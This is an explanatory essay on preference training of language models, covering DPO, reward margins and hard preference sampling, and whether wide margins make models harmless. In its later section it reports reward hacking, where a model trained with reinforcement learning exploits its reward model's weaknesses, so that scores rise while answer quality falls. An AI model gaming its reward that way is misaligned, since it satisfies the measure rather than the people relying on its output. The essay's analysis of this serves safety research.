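# Reward margins and harmlessness in language models: must training reject harmful answers, or only rank safe ones higher?

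## Preference pairs, reward scores and what "rejecting" means

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers take pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which one people judged better, and adjust the model until it scores that answer higher. The gap between the two scores is the reward margin. Companies use the method to make models helpful and harmless. A harmless model is, roughly, one that seldom produces things like instructions for a crime or abuse of a minority.

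A comparison shows only that one answer is preferred to another, but a developer who wants a harmless model wants certain answers to be rare regardless of the alternatives. Researchers disagree about how training should address this. Some want it to make the margin between safe and harmful answers as wide as possible, and some think it is enough to rank the safe answer higher. Others would penalise harmful answers independently of any comparison, and still others would add a term that directly raises the probability of safe ones. All four positions rest on the same small body of mathematics.

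### Answers as probabilities

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Before each step it gives every possible next token a probability, which depends on the prompt and on the text so far. Multiplying these numbers gives the probability of the whole answer, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

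Here x is the prompt, y is the answer with tokens y₁, y₂, …, and π is the policy, the usual name for a language model in training viewed as a probability distribution over answers. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36. Answers of a few hundred tokens have tiny probabilities, so researchers mostly work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to one, so when training lowers the probability of one answer, the total probability of the others rises by the same amount.

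A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a dispreferred one. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the prompt asks how to bribe a government official without leaving evidence. One answer recommends using an intermediary and making the payments seem to come from an ordinary citizen. Annotators preferred the other answer, which points out that bribery is illegal and suggests an attorney. Liu and colleagues note that the field commonly calls the two answers "chosen" and "rejected". These labels can confuse a debate about whether training must reject harmful answers, because "rejected" means only that an answer lost one comparison. The rejected answer may be harmless, and the chosen one may still be harmful.

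### From comparisons to scores

Training needs a number for each answer, and people supply only comparisons. The usual bridge is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score, the reward r, and that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends on the difference:

P(y_w beats y_l) = exp(r_w) / (exp(r_w) + exp(r_l)) = σ(r_w − r_l)

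The subscripts w and l stand for the winning and losing answers, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). A margin of 0 gives each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. A margin of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, 2 gives 88%, and 4 gives 98%. Developers fit a reward model by adjusting its scores to make people's comparisons as probable as possible under the formula. In practice, they minimise −log σ(r_w − r_l), averaged over all pairs.

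The formula describes real judgements fairly well. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compared the predicted chances with crowdworkers' choices. A scoring model trained on helpfulness alone followed the logistic curve closely, while one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly under-confident.

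The Bradley-Terry model has no zero point. Two answers with rewards of 5 and 3 have the same margin as two with rewards of −10 and −12, so a pair of good answers and a pair of dreadful ones can be indistinguishable under the model. Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, writes the general ranking loss as a function of the margin alone and notes that adding a constant to every score leaves all margins unchanged. The choice of function still matters, because the logistic loss always falls a little further when the margin widens, whereas the loss in identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant with a squared loss, is lowest at a fixed margin.

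For lists of more than two answers, researchers use the Plackett-Luce model. It treats a ranking as a series of picks, first the best answer from the whole list, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each pick, an answer's chance of being chosen is proportional to exp(r), where r is its reward. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the top answer comes first with probability 0.67 and the middle one then beats the last with probability 0.73, so the full order has probability 0.49. With two answers, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

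### Staying near the reference model

A reward model does not by itself change what a language model writes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers next train the policy to earn high rewards while holding it near a reference model, normally a frozen copy from before this stage. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the quantity to maximise for each prompt as

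average of r(x, y) over the policy's answers − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second part is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over answers sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. Without the penalty, training could push the policy toward answers on which the reward model is unreliable, or narrow its output to a few high-scoring answers.

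The best policy has an exact formula:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Written in terms of π*, the objective is β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The policy π doesn't affect Z(x), and the KL divergence is zero when π and π* are identical and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when π = π*.

If β is 0.1 and a safe answer's reward is 0.5 higher than a harmful one's, the odds of the safe answer over the harmful one increase by a factor of exp(0.5 / 0.1), or about 148. If the reference model produced the harmful answer nine times as often as the safe one, the optimal policy produces the safe answer about 16 times as often as the harmful one. With a margin of only 0.1, the factor is 2.7, and the harmful answer is still more than three times as likely as the safe one. No finite margin reduces the harmful answer's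 probability to exactly zero.

### Direct preference optimization

The formula for the optimum also runs backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, and even an estimate is expensive. It is the same for both answers to a prompt, though, so it drops out of the difference between them. Rafailov and colleagues built direct preference optimization (DPO) on that cancellation. They treat r̂(y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] as the policy's implicit reward, put it into the Bradley-Terry formula, and train the policy on the pairs directly, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning:

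DPO loss = −log σ(r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l)), averaged over all pairs

An implicit reward of 0 means an answer is exactly as probable as it was under the reference model, and a negative one means it has become less probable. At the paper's default β of 0.1, an implicit reward of 1 means the answer is about 22,000 times as probable as under the reference model. Over an answer of 200 tokens, that is an average increase of about 5% per token.

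The gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, shows what training does to each pair:

gradient = −β × σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)) × [∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x)]

Each training step pushes up the log-probability of the preferred answer, y_w, and pushes down that of the dispreferred answer, y_l. The same weight, σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)), scales both pushes. It is 0.5 at the start of training, when both implicit rewards are 0. It is 0.88 when the dispreferred answer's reward is higher by 2, 0.12 when the preferred answer's reward is higher by 2, and below 0.02 when the preferred answer's reward is higher by 4. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause the model to degenerate.

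A ranking loss already pushes down the probability of a harmful answer when that answer is the dispreferred one in the pair. The strength of the push depends on the gap between the two answers' scores, and it fades when the gap is wide, even if the harmful answer is still probable. Because the loss depends only on this gap, training can reduce the loss while the preferred answer becomes less likely too, an effect researchers call likelihood displacement.

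### What "rejecting" can mean

The simplest way to reject an answer is to add a separate penalty term to the loss that lowers the answer's probability. Rafailov and colleagues included a loss of this kind, called "unlikelihood", among their baselines. It raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the dispreferred one, with an adjustable coefficient on the lowering term. The two terms no longer share a weight that shrinks as the margin grows.

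Labeling an answer unacceptable rejects it regardless of which answer it is paired with. Ji and colleagues train a "cost model" on such labels to score harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below. Unlike a Bradley-Terry reward, this score has a meaningful zero, and in their tests zero fell close to the line human raters drew between safe and unsafe answers.

Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HPS*, use "rejecting" in yet another sense. Their method, hard preference sampling, starts from a loss that keeps only the first pick of the Plackett-Luce model, so the best answer must rank above all the others, whose order does not matter. They object that the full ranking teaches a model to prefer a mildly harmful answer to a worse one. A small calculation supports them, at least for the start of training. Take a safe, a mildly harmful and a severely harmful answer, all with an implicit reward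 of zero. The full Plackett-Luce loss pushes the safe answer's reward up with a strength of 2/3, the mildly harmful one's up with 1/6 and the severely harmful one's down with 5/6. The first-pick loss pushes both harmful answers' rewards down with a strength of 1/3.

With only two answers, choosing the first settles the whole ranking, so the loss is the same as DPO's. On longer lists, the loss still depends only on differences between scores, so it is a form of ranking. "Rejecting" better describes the penalty and the label, which treat harm as a property of the answer itself.

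Refusing a request is different from rejecting an answer. A refusal is itself an answer, one in which the model declines the request, so it has a probability and can win or lose a comparison. In their annotation guidelines, Ji and colleagues compare two refusals to a question about hurting people with sulfuric acid. They rate a bare "Sorry, I can't help you" as less helpful than a refusal that explains the danger and what to do after skin contact. Lowering the probability of one harmful answer doesn't guarantee a refusal, because the probability can shift to nonsense or to a different harmful answer.

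### Two datasets

Much of the research uses HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless"), a dataset that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with language models and chose between two answers at each turn. In the helpfulness part, they picked the better answer. In the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke the model (red teaming) and picked the more harmful answer, so the preferred answer is the one they did not pick. The dataset has about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. The researchers let the workers decide what counted as harm, and in a sample of about 320 comparisons, the researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time.

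In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) later read 4,200 of the preferred answers in the harmlessness part. They judged 43.7% of them harmful; the workers had chosen these over worse ones. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for instance by repeating the question or producing symbols. The remaining 11.8% declined for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. A policy that learns these pairs perfectly will often learn to favour a harmful answer over a more harmful one.

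PKU-SafeRLHF, from Peking University, records more about each answer. Ji and colleagues gathered 265,000 question-and-answer pairs on 44,600 prompts, and more than 28 annotators, with help from GPT-4, labelled each answer safe or unsafe. Unsafe answers also carry one or more of 19 harm categories and one of three severity levels. The dataset also includes 166,800 preference comparisons between two answers, some with separate verdicts on which is more helpful and which is less harmful. These verdicts can conflict. In one published example, the prompt asks how to hack a government database, and both answers describe ways to do it. The annotators judged the first more helpful and the second less harmful, and labelled both unsafe. A ranking loss that uses only the harmlessness verdict would favour the second answer.

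The labels apply to the exchange as a whole, so a safe reply to a dangerous question counts as safe. They also depend on the rubric. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes PKU-SafeRLHF labels that flipped under a stricter rubric, mostly for answers that stated harm-related facts neutrally but could still help someone do damage.

### Measuring harm

A margin on training pairs measures a difference in scores, so researchers test a model's behavior separately by giving it test prompts and examining the answers. They may report the share of answers that a judge (a person, a classifier or another language model) rates harmful. The attack success rate is the share of harmful or adversarial prompts that draw an unsafe answer. The refusal rate is the share of prompts the model declines. A high refusal rate is usually desirable on harmful prompts, but on harmless ones it indicates over-refusal, such as declining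 an innocent question because it contains an alarming keyword. A model that answered every prompt with gibberish would score zero on both harm and refusals, so low rates don't show that a model is useful.

These numbers depend heavily on the judge. For *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Only five had developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. They also ran eight automatic evaluators on identical outputs. On 1,040 answers to one type of attack, a human annotator found success rates of 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3, two open-weight models from Meta, while the evaluators' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Part of the spread arises because the evaluators measure different things. One method searches for refusal phrases and counts every answer without one as a success, including an obviously joking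 fake headline about a pizza-powered Tesla. Other evaluators assess whether the text could do harm.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates often fail to support the conclusions researchers draw from them, because the studies measured different things or measured them badly. Results are easier to trust when one team uses the same prompts and judge for every model, but a poor judge can still make them misleading. In tests by Wan and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation tool rated Llama-3 as clearly more vulnerable than Llama-2, at 7.7% against 3.5%. However, the tool flagged 34 Llama-3 answers that the human annotator passed. A phrase search classified 32 of those as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs and other weapons.

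## The case for a wide margin between safe and harmful answers

The case for a wide margin is based on the formula for the optimal policy, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r / β) / Z(x). Because the reward is in an exponent, small differences in reward become large differences in probability. If every safe answer scores well above every harmful one, harmful answers must be rare, even if the reference model often produced them.

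### How a margin limits harm

Take a single prompt and sort all possible answers into safe and harmful. Suppose that every safe answer outscores every harmful one by at least m, and let R be the highest reward of any harmful answer. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each harmful answer by at most exp(R / β) / Z(x), and that of each safe answer by at least exp((R + m) / β) / Z(x). Dividing the harmful total by the safe total cancels both R and Z(x):

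harmful odds under π* ≤ harmful odds under π_ref × exp(−m / β)

The harmful odds are the total probability of the harmful answers divided by the total probability of the safe ones.

Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer 40% of the time, so the harmful odds are 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67. With β = 0.1 and m = 0.5, exp(−m / β) is exp(−5), or 0.0067. The harmful odds drop to at most 0.0045, so at most about 0.45% of answers are harmful, or one in 220. A margin of 1 lowers the limit to 0.003%, and a margin of 1.34 lowers it to one in a million. The limit depends on the ratio of the margin to β. If β is 0.5, which holds the policy closer to the reference model, a margin of 0.5 only limits harmful answers to 20%.

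With a separate reward model, the bound applies only if training reaches the optimum. DPO's implicit reward r̂ is defined so that π = π_ref × exp(r̂ / β) for any policy π, so the same division gives the bound however well training went.

### The margin has to hold for every answer

The bound assumes a reward gap between all the safe and all the harmful answers the model could write, but training pairs contain only a few of them. Suppose that the 40% harmful share in the example consists of 10% from one harmful answer in the training pairs and 30% from harmful answers outside them. Training opens a gap of 0.5 between the safe answers and the harmful answer in the pairs, but the other harmful answers end up with the same reward as the safe ones. The harmful answer in the pairs almost disappears, but the total harmful share falls only from 40% to 33%.

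The derivation still works if only some safe answers clear the margin, with their total probability replacing that of all safe answers. If refusals make up 5% of the reference model's output and outscore every harmful answer by 0.5, the limit on harmful answers is about 5%. The bound becomes useless when the only answer known to clear the margin is one long text. A 200-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 has a total probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, and would need a margin of nearly 14 to become as likely as the harmful answers.

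A margin on training pairs therefore limits harm only if the model learns a general difference between safe and harmful answers. The choice of pairs affects how well it does. Developers often sample N answers to a prompt, take the best one as the preferred answer, and pair it with a random or the worst one from the rest. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what reward such data teach. In the simplest version, where the dispreferred answer is an independent sample, the learned gap between two answers is

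N × log(F / F′) + a term that stays bounded as N grows

F is the share of sampled answers that score no higher than the better answer, and F′ is the share that score no higher than the worse one. If the better answer is at the 90th percentile and the worse one is at the 60th, the main term puts the better answer ahead by about 1.6 when N is 4 and by about 6.5 when N is 16.

A larger N widens all the margins but makes the comparisons less varied, because the preferred answers all come from the very top of the range. In a synthetic test with 131,072 comparisons, Pukdee and colleagues found that a reward model trained with N = 2 ranked new pairs up to 10% more accurately than one trained with N = 8. On real prompts from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, the larger N helped when data were scarce, and the difference faded as the data grew.

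To improve safety, some researchers recommend sampling many flawed but not dangerous answers, because the learned gap between two answers grows with the share of samples that fall between them. They tested this on PKU-SafeRLHF by changing how often answers of different quality entered the pool. Adding low-scoring answers improved the reward model's accuracy, while adding high-scoring ones substantially reduced it. A developer who wants a wide gap between safe and harmful answers therefore needs samples from the lower part of the range, which a well-behaved model seldom produces.

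### Building the gap into the loss

DPO has no target for the margin. It weights each pair only by the current gap between the two answers' rewards, so when the gaps are equal, a pair with a dangerous answer gets the same weight as a pair that differs only in style.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, changed this by subtracting an offset Δ inside the loss:

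loss = −log σ(r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l) − Δ)

The offset is larger when the preferred answer is much better. At a margin of 2, DPO's weight on a pair has fallen to 0.12, but with an offset of 2 it is still 0.5. In the experiments, the offset was the logarithm of the difference between the two answers' scores, which is negative for differences below 1, so the method also lowers the target margin for near ties.

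One of their experiments measured toxicity, which is close to harm. They took 10,000 toxic prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset, sampled answers from the 2.7-billion-parameter model GPT-Neo, and scored the answers with a toxicity classifier. They then trained the model with six values of β. With 8,000 or 9,000 preference pairs, DPO barely reduced the toxicity of the model's output, while the version with an offset cut it by almost half. With 10,000 pairs, the gap was smaller. The offset may therefore mainly help the model learn from limited data, since nothing in the experiment suggests that DPO could not reach the same level of safety with more pairs.

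Identity preference optimization (IPO) aims at a fixed gap, as Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) note in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*. In the standard form of IPO, the target for the difference in log [π / π_ref] is 1 / (2β), which is a reward margin of 0.5 at any β, the same as in the worked example above. The squared loss penalises deviations on either side of the target, so training reduces any gap that exceeds it.

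Reward Margin Optimization pushes the other way. Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *RMO*, add a term to the DPO loss that penalises pairs whose margin is below the median:

extra loss = λ × σ((median margin − margin) / α)

The constant α sets how gradually the penalty changes, and λ sets its weight. In this term, the margin is the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, without the reference model. The method also filters out noisy pairs and builds training batches that each contain a wide spread of margins.

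Ru and colleagues trained small Llama and Pythia models on HH-RLHF and had GPT-4o compare their answers with the starting models' answers. For the one-billion-parameter Llama, the full method raised the length-adjusted win rate from 54.0% under DPO to 59.8%, while the margin term alone raised it only to 55.0%. They also varied λ, the weight on the margin term, from 0 to 3. As λ increased, the margins kept widening and the model got better at telling preferred from dispreferred answers, but the win rate peaked at λ = 2 and then fell. They suspect that a heavily weighted margin term outweighs the main loss. The results show that margins can keep growing after answers stop improving, but GPT-4o judged general quality, so they don't show what happened to harmful answers.

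### Margins in reward models

Developers can also include an offset in the loss of a separate reward model, so that it learns to score clearly better answers much higher. Llama 2's developers based the offsets on annotators' ratings of how much better one answer was. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (Qin, Feng and Yang, 2024) used GPT-4 to sort pairs from HH-RLHF into four grades, from "distinctly superior" to "negligibly better". Training with these grades raised a reward model's accuracy on the HH-RLHF test set from 60.8% to 61.7%.

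They also tried a method that needs no grades and instead uses the average margin in each training batch as the offset for pairs below that average. Accuracy on HH-RLHF rose from 58.9% to 65.2% for the smallest model tested, with 410 million parameters, but only from 71.7% to 72.0% for a model with seven billion.

Chittepu and colleagues compared several kinds of offset in DPO, using a three-billion-parameter Llama model and UltraFeedback. In their own method, annotators judge which of two preference pairs shows the stronger contrast, and the current margin of the weaker pair becomes the offset for the stronger one. They tested the models on RewardBench, which measures how often a model scores the better of two answers higher. On its safety questions, plain DPO was right 71.5% of the time, and a fixed offset of 1 made no real difference, at 71.2%. Offsets equal to the difference in the dataset's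 quality scores raised accuracy to 75.7%, and the new method reached 81.9%.

The method that scored that 81.9% used the dataset's own scores to compare pairs. When the researchers instead used 5,000 preference pairs and had GPT-4.1-mini compare the pairs, the method scored 62.4% on the safety questions, below plain DPO's 65.0%, though its answers were still the best rated of the methods they compared. The size of the offset seems to help with safety only when it accurately reflects how much better one answer is. Even if a reward model ranks every test pair correctly, a policy trained with it could still give harmful answers that none of those pairs contain.

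### Hard preference sampling

Zou and colleagues link a wide margin to harmlessness most explicitly. Their method, hard preference sampling (HPS), is meant to stop the full Plackett-Luce ranking from teaching a model to prefer mildly harmful answers to worse ones.

This effect can get stronger as training succeeds. If a safe answer has a reward of 4, and a mildly harmful and a severely harmful answer each have a reward of 0, the first pick pushes the mildly harmful answer's reward down with a strength of only 0.02, because the safe answer is already far ahead, while the second pick pushes it up with a strength of 0.5. The gap between the safe and the mildly harmful answer then shrinks until the first pick pushes down harder. The ranking stays the same, but the odds bound depends on the size of the gap.

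In their view, DPO on pairs has a different weakness. When a prompt has many answers, people usually train on only the best and the worst, which leaves out the harmful answers in between.

HPS sets the best answer, y₁, against all the others at once:

loss = −log { exp(r̂₁) / [exp(r̂₁) + (n − 1) × Σ qᵢ exp(r̂ᵢ)] }

Here n is the number of answers, r̂ is the implicit reward from DPO, and the sum runs over the n − 1 dispreferred answers. Each weight qᵢ is proportional to exp(γsᵢ), where sᵢ is the answer's score under an outside reward model, and the weights add up to one. If γ is 0, the weights are equal, and the loss is the one for the first pick in the Plackett-Luce model. A positive γ puts more weight on dispreferred answers with high scores, which Zou and colleagues call "hard" because they are difficult to tell from the best answer. For three dispreferred answers with scores of 2, 1 and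 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 when γ is 1. When γ is 5, the weight on the highest-scoring answer is more than 0.99.

The reasoning comes from image recognition and other fields where models learn most from wrong answers that are close to the right one. A model that can separate the best answer from its closest rival should also be able to separate it from the others. Zou and colleagues raised γ from −5 to 5 during training, so the model began with the easiest comparisons and ended with the hardest.

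Processing a hundred answers per prompt is slow, so in practice they draw a single dispreferred answer each time, using the weights as probabilities. Training took 64 hours, compared with 168 for the full list and 63 for ordinary pairs. If the one sampled answer y stands in for the whole sum, the loss simplifies to

−log σ(r̂(y₁) − r̂(y) − log(n − 1))

This has the same form as DPO with an offset, except that the offset is the same for every pair. With 100 answers, the offset is log 99, or about 4.6. The weight on each pair then starts at 0.99, compared with 0.5 in DPO, and doesn't fall to 0.5 until the reward margin reaches 4.6. Some of the wide margins that HPS produces may come from this larger weight rather than from the choice of hard answers.

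### What the theorem covers

The main theoretical result concerns the limit in which γ grows without bound. The weights then concentrate on one rival. Zou and colleagues also let the number of rivals grow, which allows them to drop a term from the denominator, and the loss for a prompt becomes

−(reward of the best answer − reward of its closest rival)

By the theorem, minimising this loss is the same as maximising the gap. The loss matches the form of the odds bound well, because both depend on the highest-scoring harmful answer.

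The theorem only partly matches the bound, though, because it covers just the rivals in the training list, while the bound requires a gap over every harmful answer the model could write. The weights also favour the rival with the highest score under the outside reward model, but the theorem is about the rival with the highest implicit reward under the policy, and the proof works only if these are the same answer. A second theorem gives HPS a better guarantee than the Plackett-Luce loss on how fast its error shrinks with more data, but that error is the distance from an ideal preference model, not the number of harmful answers.

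HPS is still a ranking loss even with its weights, and adding a constant to every reward does not change the loss. For example, the loss is the same whether the best answer has a reward of 3 and the others 0, or the best has −5 and the others −8. In the second case, every answer in the list has become less likely than it was under the reference model, and answers outside the list have gained that probability.

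The loss also contains no information about which answers are harmful. It sets the top answer against all the others, including a harmless one that came a close second. For prompts with two good answers, Zou and colleagues suggest in an appendix adding a loss term that ranks the second answer above everything below it. Apart from the weights, this restores the second pick of the Plackett-Luce model. If the second answer were mildly harmful, the extra term would do what they object to, so someone has to judge beforehand whether that answer is acceptable, which a ranking alone cannot show.

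### What the experiments measured

Zou and colleagues tested HPS on an instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B. They used the HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF datasets. For each prompt, they added 100 answers from another Llama model and scored them with the reward model Skywork-Reward. The table compares three training methods that use DPO's implicit reward. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the reward scores, and people rated answers from 1 to 5.

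| | Full list (Plackett-Luce) | Pairs (ordinary DPO) | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin on HH-RLHF | −0.795 | 0.349 | 2.723 |
| Margin on PKU-SafeRLHF | −6.852 | −5.441 | −5.359 |
| Reward score on HH-RLHF | 0.430 | 0.431 | 0.430 |
| Reward score on PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.412 | 0.417 | 0.407 |
| Human rating | 3.69 | 3.82 | 3.93 |

The margins in the table are not multiplied by β. On HH-RLHF, HPS's margin of 2.723 means that the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the dispreferred answer's is about 15 times what it was under the reference model. With ordinary DPO, it is 1.4 times. On PKU-SafeRLHF, which has the more detailed safety labels, all three methods have negative margins, meaning that training made the dispreferred answer more likely relative to the preferred one, by a factor of about 210 with HPS and 230 with ordinary DPO.

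The sign of the margin changed with the training data. When Zou and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF and tested on PKU-SafeRLHF, HPS had a margin of 5.725 and ordinary DPO 1.346. When they trained on PKU-SafeRLHF and tested on HH-RLHF, both margins were close to −5. They present the positive result as evidence that HPS transfers well to new data. Oddly, training on HH-RLHF produced better margins on PKU-SafeRLHF than training on PKU-SafeRLHF itself, and they don't explain why.

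The large gain on HH-RLHF also depended on the settings. Zou and colleagues combined HPS with four other formulas for the implicit reward, and it improved the margin each time, but usually by much less. With IPO, the margin rose from −0.382 to −0.321. When they varied β for the DPO version, HPS produced a positive margin only at β = 0.1, and there it moved further from the reference model than ordinary DPO did, with a divergence of 11.8 on the preferred answers against 8.5. At β = 0.25, its margin was −0.146 and ordinary DPO's was −0.206.

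Zou and colleagues infer from the wider margin that HPS produces fewer harmful outputs, but neither the paper nor its appendices include a count of them. The other measurements provide little evidence. The methods' ArmoRM scores were nearly equal, and on PKU-SafeRLHF HPS scored slightly below ordinary DPO. For each metric, the researchers sampled five answers per method and reported only the highest-scoring one, which is a poor way to detect harm. If one answer in five were harmful, all five would be harmful only about once in 3,000 prompts, so the reported score could nearly always come from a safe answer.

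The human ratings come from 20 people, who judged answers to 30 prompts. Their guidelines listed safety alongside correctness, helpfulness and clarity, but the paper reports only a single score for overall quality. Qwen2.5-72B, a language model used as a judge, rated HPS's answers better than ordinary DPO's on 59% of HH-RLHF prompts and worse on 14%. These results suggest that HPS improves the quality of answers, at least when only the best of several samples counts, but they don't show whether it makes harmful answers rarer.

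### If the preferred answer's reward changes

The inference from margin to harm depends on a premise that Zou and colleagues state openly. A larger margin makes the dispreferred answer less likely "given a fixed reward for the preferred response". The premise is necessary because the margin, in the units of the table, is a difference between two changes:

margin = change in log π(y_w | x) − change in log π(y_l | x)

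Both changes in log-probability are relative to the reference model. If the preferred answer's probability stays the same, a margin of 2.723 means that the dispreferred answer has become 15 times less likely. But the margin is also 2.723 if the preferred answer's log-probability rises by 4 and the dispreferred answer's rises by 1.277, which makes the dispreferred answer 3.6 times as likely as before. The margin is the same again if they fall by 4 and 6.723, which makes the preferred answer 55 times less likely and the dispreferred one about 830 times less likely.

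The HPS loss doesn't hold the preferred answer's reward constant, so training can raise or lower it. The divergence of 11.8 on preferred answers suggests that their probabilities changed a good deal. Zou and colleagues don't report the changes in the preferred and harmful answers' rewards separately, so the published margins are compatible with either a rise or a fall in the preferred answer's reward.

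Whether a fall in both probabilities is bad for safety depends on which answers become more likely. If the probability moves to other refusals and careful explanations, the model may be as safe as the margin suggests. If it moves to harmful answers that were not in the list, the measured margin would stay wide anyway. Even if the premise holds, the margin on a test pair covers only one dispreferred answer, whereas the 40% in the worked example was the total for all harmful answers.

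The emphasis on hard answers adds to this uncertainty. The 100 extra answers came from a model that had already been trained with DPO, and the reward model that scored them had been trained in safety, so many of the highest-scoring rivals were probably harmless. For those prompts, the later part of HPS training mostly separated a good answer from slightly less good ones. This is hard to reconcile with Pukdee and colleagues' advice to keep plenty of low-scoring answers in safety data.

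Chittepu and colleagues found a related problem when they compared two versions of their method. The version that gave every preference pair equal representation in training ranked 80% of test pairs correctly, compared with 71% for the version that used pairs with a strong contrast more often. But it wrote worse answers, which beat plain DPO's in 58% of comparisons, compared with 62% for the other version. They suspect it overfitted to noisy preferences between similar answers. Training on pairs of very similar answers can also do harm by making both answers less likely.

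### A wide margin under a flawed scorer

The odds bound counts a reward as correct if it scores safe answers above harmful ones. Real scorers make mistakes, and the exponent that suppresses low-scoring answers also amplifies those mistakes.

In the earlier example, the model starts with 40% harmful answers, with β = 0.1 and a margin of 0.5. If the scorer wrongly gives a small group of harmful answers, 1% of the reference model's output, the same reward as safe ones, the optimal policy produces harmful answers 2.1% of the time, up from 0.45%. Doubling the margin on all the other harmful answers only reduces this to 1.6%, because the misjudged group still gets the same reward as safe answers. If the scorer instead rates that group 0.5 above the safe answers, the group grows from 1% of the output to 71%. Doubling all the rewards would then widen every correct margin but also push the group above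 99%.

In HPS, one reward model helps decide which answer counts as best and how much weight each rival gets. If it ranks a harmful answer first, the loss pushes every safe answer in the list below it, and a wider margin makes the error worse. The reported margins can't reveal this mistake when the same faulty preference defines which answer should win. Human labels don't guarantee a safe top answer either, because the preferred answers in HH-RLHF are often harmful.

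A flawed scorer limits what selection can achieve, even without further training. Qin and colleagues sampled up to 256 answers per prompt and used a reward model to choose the best. As the number of answers grew, the chosen ones improved at first, according to GPT-4 and a larger reward model, then levelled off or got slightly worse. With one of the reward models, the best results came from choosing among only eight answers.

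Weaknesses in the reward model matter more in reinforcement learning, because the policy keeps producing new answers and training reinforces whichever ones score well. The policy is therefore likely to learn to exploit any weakness, which researchers call reward hacking. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, observed this in a recent Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. They trained the model separately on mental health counselling and creative writing, using reward models that had learned from pairwise preferences. Clinical psychologists provided the preferences for the counselling reward model.

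In both tasks, the reward model's scores kept rising through 200 training steps, while the quality of the answers peaked and then declined. Scores on MindEval, a benchmark of counselling conversations, fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37, and scores on a creative writing benchmark fell from 58.9 to 54.8. The answers also became repetitive. By the end, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic".

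Baldo and colleagues then used another language model to search samples during training for bad habits that the reward model seemed to reward. For each habit it found, they subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward of any answer that showed it. The final scores rose to 3.80 for counselling and 60.5 for writing. Averaged over the last part of training, the reward model rated these better policies lower than the ones trained without penalties, at 0.92 against 1.00 in counselling and 10.9 against 12.2 in writing. They also retrained the reward model on these habits, but that didn't prevent reward hacking.

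These experiments used reinforcement learning, whereas methods like HPS train on a fixed set of answers, so the policy has less opportunity to find the scorer's weak points. The benchmarks also measured quality more than harm. The closest to a safety measure was MindEval's score for ethical and professional conduct. For the model without penalties, that score fell from a peak of 4.13 to 3.98 late in training, even as its reward rose.

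## The case that ranking the safe answer higher is enough

Defenders of plain ranking argue that a loss only has to compare answers. With enough comparisons, they say, the ratios between answers' probabilities determine how probable each answer should be, so a separate penalty on harmful answers adds nothing. A wider margin also makes errors in the scores do more damage, which is one reason to require only that training rank safe answers higher.

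### Why comparisons could be enough

Comparisons determine the rewards for a prompt only up to a constant, and the optimal policy doesn't depend on that constant. Adding k to the reward of every answer to a prompt multiplies both exp(r / β) for each answer and the normalizer Z(x) by exp(k / β), so the factor cancels.

The ratios between answers' probabilities also determine the probabilities themselves, because these add up to one. For any answer y₀,

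π(y₀ | x) = 1 / Σ [π(y | x) / π(y₀ | x)], summed over all answers y

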